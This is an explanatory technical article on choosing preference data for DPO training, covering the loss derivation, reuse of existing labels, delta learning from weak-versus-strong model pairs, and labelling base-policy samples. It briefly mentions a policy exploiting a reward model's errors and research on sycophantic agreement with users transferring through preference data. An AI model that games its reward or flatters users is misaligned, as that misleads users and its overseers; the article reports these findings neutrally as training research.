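# Choosing preference data for DPO when the current policy's samples cannot be labelled

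## How DPO-style training uses preference labels, and why fresh ones run short

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a judge preferred. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons to score responses. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, sampling new responses from it throughout. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It trains the language model on a fixed set of comparisons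 with an ordinary classification loss.

The file of preference labels stays fixed while the model changes with every update. After some training, many of the labels may concern responses the model no longer writes, while nobody has judged the ones it writes now. Collecting those judgements takes time and money, so developers look for preference pairs they can get without waiting. They disagree about which pairs work best.

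A *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ gives the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with the whole response $y$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or word fragments), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The *base policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model before preference training, usually one that developers have already trained to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). DPO starts from the base policy and keeps a frozen copy of it as a reference. The *current policy*, or iterate, $\pi_\theta$, is the model at a given step.

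### What a preference label measures

Write $y_w$ for the response that the judge chose and $y_l$ for the one that lost. Turning such a preference pair into a training signal takes an assumption about how judges choose. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

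If two responses have equal rewards, judges choose each one half the time. With a reward gap of 1, they choose the better response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula from a model of the judge. In that model, the judge perceives each response's reward plus random noise, drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, and picks the response with the larger total. A single label is therefore a noisy measurement of the reward gap, and a second judge may well reverse it.

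The preference probabilities depend only on differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot reveal absolute rewards. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of a single reference response makes the reward unique. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, so the ambiguity does not harm DPO.

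### From the reward to the DPO loss

RLHF and DPO share an objective. They seek the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output.

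This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the base policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big).$$

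The quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

The formula reweights the base policy, and the weights can be extreme. If $\beta=0.1$ and two responses have rewards that differ by 1, the optimal policy multiplies the base policy's odds of writing the better response rather than the worse one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, although judges would prefer the better one only 73% of the time. The optimal policy can differ greatly from the base policy when the base policy seldom writes its best responses.

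Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The step that makes DPO work is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$, and abbreviate the difference of log-ratios as

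$$h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The negative log-likelihood of the labels is then the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big].$$

The policy's *implicit reward* is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It replaces the reward model that RLHF trains separately. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a policy that expresses it in this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect comparisons between responses to it. This result does not guarantee that a particular network can reach that policy.

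Two other losses use the same ingredients. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, is a squared error with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_\theta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2\Big].$$

The hinge loss stops pushing on a pair once its margin is wide enough:

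$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-\beta h_\theta)\big].$$

The hinge loss goes back to *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which compared the policy's raw log-probabilities and used a separate term to keep the model near its starting point. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) added the reference policy, which gives the form above, but tunes the scale factor inside the loss separately from the KL penalty. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), DPO tries to match the true reward margin of each pair, whereas IPO aims for the same margin on every pair. IPO therefore pushes harder than DPO on pairs of nearly equal quality and less hard on pairs where one response is much better.

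### Why the policy leaves its labelled pairs behind

Data are *on-policy* when the policy being trained produced the responses, and *off-policy* when any other source did. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definitions and treats them as separate from the distinction between *online* methods, which gather data during training, and *offline* methods, which learn from data gathered beforehand. Samples from the base policy are on-policy at the first step of DPO, when the current policy is still the base policy. Every later update makes them a little more off-policy.

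The gradient of the loss shows how the gap opens:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the winner relative to that of the loser, with a weight that is larger the more the implicit reward favours the loser. At the start all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has weight 0.5. Once the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by 3, the weight is below 0.05. The labelled pairs therefore contribute less to the updates as the model learns them.

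The update also changes the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair, because the same parameters produce them all. The loss does not control how those probabilities change, since it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two labelled responses. It can therefore decrease while both labelled responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls more. The probability they lose then moves to responses outside the data.

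DPO training may also have no natural stopping point. Most datasets hold one label per pair, so in the data the winner beats the loser 100% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite reward gap fits that win rate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect on a toy problem with three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairs, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO drove the probability of the top response to 1 at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. IPO, which targets a finite gap, stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. DPO still pushes a language model towards an infinite gap, although the model will not get there if it sees each pair only once or twice, and early stopping helps.

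### What a fresh label takes

If a developer wanted every label to compare responses from the current policy, each round of training would begin by sampling two responses per prompt from that policy. The developer would wait for a judge to compare each pair and then run the update, which would make the new labels slightly stale.

When people label the pairs, the main problem is the wait. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, at an estimated 10 to 70 US cents per pair. The whole effort took roughly nine months. Zhao and colleagues used 64,000 human-labelled pairs for summarisation. At the Skywork team's pace and prices, labelling that many would take 21 to 32 weeks and cost about 6,400 to 45,000 dollars. Zhao and colleagues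 trained in batches of 32, so one pass through the data is 2,000 updates. If each update had to wait for labels on its own fresh samples, it would wait about two to three hours, with annotators working in shifts around the clock.

The updates are quick. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), supervised fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour. DPO does more work per example because it scores two responses under two policies, but the same number of human labels would still take that annotation team three to five weeks. A larger team would shorten the wait, and a developer can label in big rounds instead of at every step, though the labels then become outdated within each round. A textbook chapter on preference data from the publisher Manning lists the cost and complexity of collection and the need for on-policy data as the area's two main challenges.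 The need for on-policy data makes collection more costly and complex, because on-policy labels lose their value as soon as the policy changes.

A model judge removes most of the delay and nearly all the expense of human labelling. *Balancing the Budget* puts annotation by a language model at 0.1 to 1 cent per example, against 50 cents to a dollar for a human. An older estimate, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), was 6 cents against 67 for one preference label, at the prices of the time and excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the model. The remaining concern is accuracy. The ranking model that Liu and colleagues trained agreed with the human label on 73% of held-out summarisation pairs and 70% of held-out assistant dialogues. Some of the disagreement is noise in the human labels, which no judge could predict, and the rest is the judge's error. The held-out pairs also came from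 the same datasets as the judge's training data, so these figures don't measure its accuracy on samples from a policy that has since changed.

### Two needs that fresh labels serve

The case for on-policy data often runs together two jobs that preference pairs can do.

One purpose of the preference pairs is to determine the optimal policy, so the loss should have a single minimum, at $\pi^*$. Whether it does depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the data include the responses that a policy might give. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum when the pairs come from a distribution that gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, and to no others. They also show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose there are three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and the pairs contain only the first two.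 The loss then fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of those two. If judges always prefer the first and $\beta=1$, that ratio is about 1.65. A policy with probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0% satisfies it, but so does one with 6.2%, 3.8% and 90%, whose most likely response was never judged. The DPO loss has the same problem because it also depends only on ratios between the probabilities of responses in the pairs.

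This requirement does not depend on the current policy. Pairs from an unrelated model would work if there were enough of them, they covered everything, and the network could represent the answer.

Labelled pairs are also needed to correct the current policy's own mistakes. A model picks up habits during training that it lacked at the start, and if no labelled pair contains a habit, no term in the loss directly discourages it. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a summariser directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Training on ranked samples from their own SFT model converged, and they suspected that the unfamiliar text in the old data had caused the problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two runs also differed in their labels, with humans judging the old pairs and a model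 ranking the new ones. The run that converged also used samples from the model's starting point, not its later iterates, and its summaries still ended up much longer than the SFT model's, at about 38 words against 24.

A preference dataset can cover every response thinly and hold almost nothing on the few dozen phrasings that the current policy favours. With unlimited labels that would not matter, because training could only end at the optimum. With a finite set, the model has to generalise, and it may do so badly on the responses it is most likely to produce. Conversely, pairs from the current policy can leave the optimum undetermined. If the best answer has a probability of one in a million under the current policy, the developer will almost never sample it, so judges will rarely have the chance to prefer it.

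### The three workarounds

Liu and colleagues describe three ways to obtain preference pairs when fresh labels are unavailable. They call these "direct", "sft-sample-rank" and "rso-sample-rank", where RSO stands for their own method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization. Fresh labelling is the standard for judging all three. Each starts from an existing set of human comparisons, whose responses came from a mixture of policies that the developer may not know.

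| Option | Who produces the responses | Who labels the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| direct | Whatever policies the existing dataset came from | The human judges of that dataset |
| sft-sample-rank | The base policy, before training starts | A reward model trained on the existing dataset |
| rso-sample-rank | An estimate of the optimal policy, approximated by filtering samples from the base policy | The same reward model |
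| Fresh labelling | The current policy, again at every step or round | A human or a model judge, each time |

Only the method in the last row uses on-policy pairs throughout training. It is called online DPO when a model judges the pairs. The pairs in "rso-sample-rank" come from a reward-model-based estimate of the policy that training should produce, so they match the current policy only towards the end of training, and only if that estimate is accurate.

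Liu and colleagues prefer that option on statistical grounds, because the aim is to estimate $\pi^*$ and so the samples should come from $\pi^*$. But they also note that the equation linking preferences to $\pi^*$ holds whatever distribution the two responses come from. The equation therefore gives "direct" the same target as the others, so any advantage of the sampled pairs has to come from finite data, imperfect coverage or the limits of the network.

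In practice, the boundaries between the rows are looser than the table suggests. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard DPO recipe as sampling pairs from the reference policy and having humans label them, which matches the second row but with a better judge than the reward model. They add that one would rather reuse public datasets. The choice of judge also complicates comparisons between the rows. The second and third rows add no new human judgments, since the reward model learned preferences only from the dataset that "direct" uses unchanged. But moving from "direct" to either of them changes the source of both the responses and the labels, so a better result does not by itself show which change caused it.

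## The case for reusing existing preference data

The simplest of the three workarounds is to train on existing labelled pairs, even though other models wrote the responses. Under certain conditions, the source of the pairs makes no difference to what DPO learns. Existing labels are also cheap, and many of them come from people. Experiments since 2025 have given this approach unexpected support, as pairs written by two weak models, with no judge, have improved stronger models.

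### When the source of the pairs makes no difference

Take one prompt and two responses, $i$ and $j$, and suppose that judges prefer $i$ with probability $p$. Write $\Delta$ for the policy's implicit reward for $i$ minus its implicit reward for $j$. With many labels on this pair, the average DPO loss is

$$\ell(\Delta)=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

This is the cross-entropy between the judges' choices and the choices the implicit reward predicts. Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, so it has a single minimum, where $\sigma(\Delta)=p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, so at the minimum the implicit reward gap $\Delta$ equals the true gap $r_i-r_j$.

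The full loss is a sum of terms like the one above, weighted by how often each pair appears in the dataset, which depends on the models that wrote the responses. All the true gaps come from one reward function, so the optimal policy $\pi^*$ minimises every term at once, and therefore minimises the sum for any positive weights. In most weighted sums, changing the weights moves the minimum, because a better fit to one term worsens the fit to another.

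Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta=1$. Judges prefer B to A 73% of the time, A to C 73% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. To match those rates, the policy must make B about 2.72 times as likely as A, and A about 2.72 times as likely as C. The only distribution that does that gives A a probability of 0.245, B 0.665 and C 0.090.

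Suppose the dataset instead comes from a poor model that hardly ever writes B, so 98% of the labels compare A with C and 1% go to each of the other two pairs. The optimum is still 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. It would be the same even with no comparisons of B with C, because the other two gaps determine the third.

The argument rests on five assumptions:

- Judges choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, with one reward function behind every label.
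- The network can represent $\pi^*$. In the example, the policy can set each probability freely, whereas a language model's parameters affect all its responses together.
- The pairs connect the responses, so that a chain of comparisons leads from any response to any other. If nobody ever compares B with A or C, its probability is undetermined.
- Labels are plentiful and training reaches the minimum. With only 100 labels on A against B, and no help from other pairs, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of about 0.23 around its true value of 1.
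- The loss is the logistic one that DPO uses.

The choice of loss matters even when judges follow Bradley-Terry exactly. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) derive the optimum of IPO and find that it depends on each response's average win rate against the sampling distribution. In the example above, with their regularisation parameter set to 1, IPO's log-probability gap between B and A would be about 0.23 if nearly all the opponents were A, and 0.15 if nearly all were C. Chen, He and colleagues also call DPO's invariance fragile because it depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Real data may violate the other assumptions too, in which case the source of the pairs can matter again. But if all five hold, fresh samples could only make learning more efficient, not lead to a better final policy.

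### What existing labels offer in practice

When people have labelled the pairs, training uses their judgements directly. The two sampling options rely on a reward model, and the policy can learn to exploit that model's errors. Liu and colleagues, who favour sampling, warn that keeping only the highest-scoring samples trusts the reward model too much. Training directly on human labels avoids this problem, although the policy can still learn the labellers' biases, such as a preference for long answers.

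Training directly on existing preference data also saves a good deal of computation, because it requires neither sampling new responses nor training a reward model. For summarisation, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 candidate responses for each of about 117,000 training prompts, some 7.5 million in total. They also trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters for a policy with 770 million.

Finally, one dataset can serve many models. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, built a preference dataset for their one-billion-parameter version from several models' responses, ranked by a language-model judge. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained that version on the dataset with DPO, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. They also used the same pairs to train six models from the Qwen, Gemma,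 Aya and Mistral families, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The dataset had not been built for any of these six, but each model's average score rose.

### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first

DPO needs a reference policy, and the natural choice is the model that wrote the responses. With a reused dataset, the developer often doesn't have that model. Rafailov and colleagues proposed a remedy in the original DPO paper: fine-tune the model on the preferred responses first, and use the result as both the reference and the starting point for DPO. In symbols,

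$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred responses in their dialogue experiments, where no supervised fine-tuned model was available. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned on the preferred responses for dialogue.

After this step, the model writes text that resembles the preferred responses in the data. The pairs are then closer to on-policy when DPO starts, so its updates act on responses the model has some chance of producing. This step needs no new data, since it uses what the developer already has.

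Fine-tuning the reference on the winning responses also changes DPO's optimal policy, because that policy is a reweighting of the reference. The labels then count twice, once in fine-tuning and once in DPO. In the example with three responses, if the three pairs are equally common, A accounts for 33% of the winners, B for 54% and C for 13%. If fine-tuning reproduces these frequencies exactly, DPO's optimum becomes 18.1% for A, 79.3% for B and 2.6% for C.

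The effect is much worse with the lopsided dataset. B makes up less than 2% of the winners because it rarely appears, and the optimum gives it a probability of 0.051, against 0.836 for A. The best response is now the least likely, although every label is sound. A real network generalises and would not copy the frequencies so exactly, but the invariance argument no longer applies when a developer builds the reference from the pairs.

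Fine-tuning can also make the model worse when the preferred responses are weaker than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and removed the responses of every model that rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a public ranking. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining preferred responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs, without fine-tuning first, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

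### Learning from the gap between two weak models

Geng and colleagues explain this result with the delta learning hypothesis: a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when imitating the better one would not help it. They first tested this with the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond the heading counts in the examples.

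Geng and colleagues based their main experiment on the recipe of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had GPT-4o score responses from many strong models. The experiment kept the recipe's 271,000 prompts and starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the responses. For each prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one, with no judge comparing them.

The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, and Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5. DPO on the new pairs raised the starting model's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 model, which was trained on far more expensive pairs. Generating the new responses took about 6% of the original computation, and labelling them with the size rule avoided roughly $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation. The rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs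 gave an average of 62.9, so the rule's errors did little harm.

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Scores rose with the quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Using a stronger model to write the preferred responses brought little further benefit once that model was about as good as the one being trained.

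A short calculation shows what DPO learns from such data. Let $\pi_c$ be the model that writes the preferred responses and $\pi_r$ the one that writes the rejected ones. If a pair contains responses $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $a$ is the preferred one:

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_c(a\mid x)}{\pi_r(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_c(b\mid x)}{\pi_r(b\mid x)}\right).$$

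This has the Bradley-Terry form, with $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ as the reward. The optimum of the standard DPO loss is therefore

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

provided that both models can produce every response. The trained model keeps its own distribution and shifts it in the direction that separates the stronger model from the weaker one, which is how it can end up better than both. But the invariance argument gives no support to this use of old pairs. It assumes that the label on a pair is independent of who wrote the responses, and in delta learning the authorship is the label.

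### From a small recipe to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning in its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the preference data for the reasoning version, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The team had previously relied on a judge and a varied pool of models, but few models with openly available reasoning traces existed for such a pool.

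The team had already trained the model on so much good reasoning that training it further to imitate Qwen3 32B made it worse. DPO still improved it, as the last row of this table shows.

| Model in training | Preferred over rejected | Before | Fine-tuned on preferred | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, weak models only | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, weak models only | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
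| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own responses over Llama-3.2-3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, development version | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

The first three rows come from Geng and colleagues and average eight benchmarks, while the Olmo row averages ten, with only some overlap. Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same tests as Olmo, so the Olmo result is not a case of learning from weak data. It shows that training on a contrast between responses can still improve a model after imitation has stopped helping. The benefit also lasted through the next stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In single runs, the model trained with DPO first finished at 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one that skipped DPO.

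For the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning, the team combined delta pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, and the mixture beat either source alone. Their first attempt at the judged pairs failed, and they suspected that using newer and better models to write the responses had made the two responses in each pair too similar in quality. The judged pairs began to help once the team made sure to include responses from weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one.

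Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the idea to pairs of mathematical reasoning traces. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer a 7B model's traces to a 3B model's, without checking any answers. The gains were similar to those from DeepSeek-R1 traces that a verifier had sorted into right and wrong. In a second experiment, they used one model to write both traces and varied whether each was correct. Accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four combinations, even when the preferred trace had the wrong answer and the rejected one had the right answer. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from DPO training on such text regardless of which trace is labelled as preferred, though Geng and colleagues found that reversing the preferences made models worse.

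Other developers can reuse the Olmo 3 pairs, but they may need to adjust their training setup. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO made the model less accurate. The rules that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks had changed the main subnetwork for 54% of tokens. Turning those rules off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved the responses while preserving the model's reasoning.

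### What the position gives up

The reward $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ contains every difference between the two models, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 60% of its responses and the weaker one in 40%, and the responses differ in no other way. Curci and colleagues prove that someone who looked only for a feature like this could pick the preferred response with a success rate of

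$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|,$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the two models' rates of using it. Here that is 60%. It looks like a weak bias, but DPO amplifies it. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds of bullet points by $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300. More data from the same two models would not help, because every batch has the same bias.

Measured biases are often larger than that. Curci and colleagues found that the preferred response was the longer one in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, against 55% in the judged OLMo 2 dataset. The Olmo 3 team saw the same length bias and, for chat data, kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Filtering for length does not remove other differences between the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with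 the user can pass to the trained model through pairs that seem unrelated to that tendency.

Curci and colleagues also dispute the benchmark gains. They kept the prompts of the OLMo 2 dataset and replaced its responses with those of one larger and one smaller model from the same family. Averaged over several such pairs of models, this data lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's score by 0.14 points, whereas the judged dataset had raised it by 4.8. Taking responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models they tried, but it remained well below that of the judged data. The variety of models producing the responses therefore seems to explain only part of the difference, and the judge's decisions on individual pairs may explain much of the rest.

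These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the judged data for OLMo-2-7B-SFT as well as for Tülu, at 55.0 against 54.8. The two groups trained mostly different models on different generators' responses, and Curci and colleagues did not test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that had worked best. Delta learning evidently can work, but a developer can't assume that any pair of larger and smaller models will work. In Geng and colleagues' own experiments, pairing Qwen 2.5 72B with the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour because even the rejected responses were better than its own.

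When human or model judges label a dataset, the label depends much less on which model wrote the response, since the judge can prefer either model's. But like delta pairs, these datasets have no labels for mistakes that the model picks up during training. The Olmo 3 team found that scores on different tasks peaked after different amounts of preference data and then fell, so they trained on datasets of several sizes and used benchmark scores to choose among the resulting models. Even a recipe without a judge therefore needed some fresh evaluation of the model being trained.

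## The case for labelling samples from the base policy

Existing preference data contain other models' mistakes and may miss those of the model being trained. To capture those, a developer can sample responses from the base policy, label them once, and then train on them. Liu and colleagues call this option "sft-sample-rank".

### One round of sampling and labelling

The developer draws $k$ responses to each prompt from the base policy. A reward model scores each response, a pairing rule turns the scored responses into preference pairs, and DPO trains on those pairs with the base policy as its reference. The developer does no further sampling or labelling.

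Scoring each response takes less work than comparing pairs when $k$ is large. With 16 responses, 16 calls to a reward model rank all 120 pairs, whereas a judge who compared every pair separately would make 120 decisions. People can still do the labelling, as in the standard recipe from Rafailov and colleagues, but they would normally see only a few responses per prompt.

For tasks with checkable answers, a program can label the responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) sampled 20 solutions to each of about 2,600 LeetCode programming problems, split each problem's solutions into ten random pairs, and preferred the solution in each pair that passed more tests. DPO on these pairs raised the average share of tests passed from 18.8% to 30.2%.

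The sampling settings matter too, because the model learns little from a pair of near-identical responses. Matrenok and colleagues sampled from the unmodified distribution (temperature 1). In early experiments with their own training method, they found that a lower temperature made the rewards less varied and the results worse.

### Why begin with the model's own responses

When training starts, the current policy is the base policy, so these pairs are on-policy. A short calculation shows what that buys. Suppose the developer pairs two random samples from the base policy, and let $w(y)$ be the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to another such sample. Every pair has weight 0.5 at the first step. Averaging over samples and labels, the direction of the first DPO update is

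$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

When the pairs are sampled from the base policy, the DPO gradient starts in the same direction as the policy gradient that reinforcement learning would follow to raise the model's win rate against the base policy. The match is exact only for the first step. With pairs from another model, the two directions generally differ, and the update may act mainly on responses the model would hardly ever write.

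The samples also contain the model's real errors at roughly the rate it makes them. If the model invents a source in 5% of its responses to some prompt, 16 samples have a 56% chance of including at least one such response. A judge who notices the invented source will mark the response down, and DPO will make responses like it less likely.

Another advantage is that one model writes both responses, so the label cannot be predicted from authorship, whereas in delta learning it can. *AIR* (2025) tested datasets in which the model's own SFT version always wrote half the responses and other models wrote the rest. Performance fell substantially when the SFT version wrote all the preferred responses or all the rejected ones. The suspected cause is that the model learned superficial marks of authorship.

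*3D-Properties* (2024) reports better results on mathematics from training on pairs of the model's own solutions than on pairs in which the dataset's solution was always preferred to one by Qwen1.5-7B. That comparison can't isolate the benefit of on-policy data, because the source of each solution in the second set perfectly predicted its label.

### From SLiC to RS-DPO

The procedure is older than DPO. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022), which introduced the original SLiC method, sampled several candidates from a fine-tuned model and trained it to favour those most similar to a reference text. Similarity is a poor target when the reference is mediocre, because a better candidate is penalised for differing from it.

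Zhao and colleagues replaced similarity with a model of human preference. They sampled eight summaries of each Reddit post and tried two kinds of labeller. One scored each summary separately, and the other compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, which produced seven pairs per post. The pairwise labeller matched human judgments slightly more often, at 73.2% against 71.3%.

The SFT model's summaries beat human-written ones 45% of the time, as judged by the pairwise labeller. Training on tournament pairs raised this to about 86%, compared with 83% for training directly on the old human comparisons. The three-point advantage is weak evidence, because the same model labelled the training pairs and graded the results. When the separate scorer labelled the pairs, the win rate was 82% to 84%, about the same as for direct training.

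Human raters who were shown four summaries chose the tournament-trained model's as the best 73% of the time, compared with 13% for the human-written summary and 5% for the SFT model's. They did not compare it with the model trained directly on old data, so this result supports the method but does not show that it works better than reusing that data.

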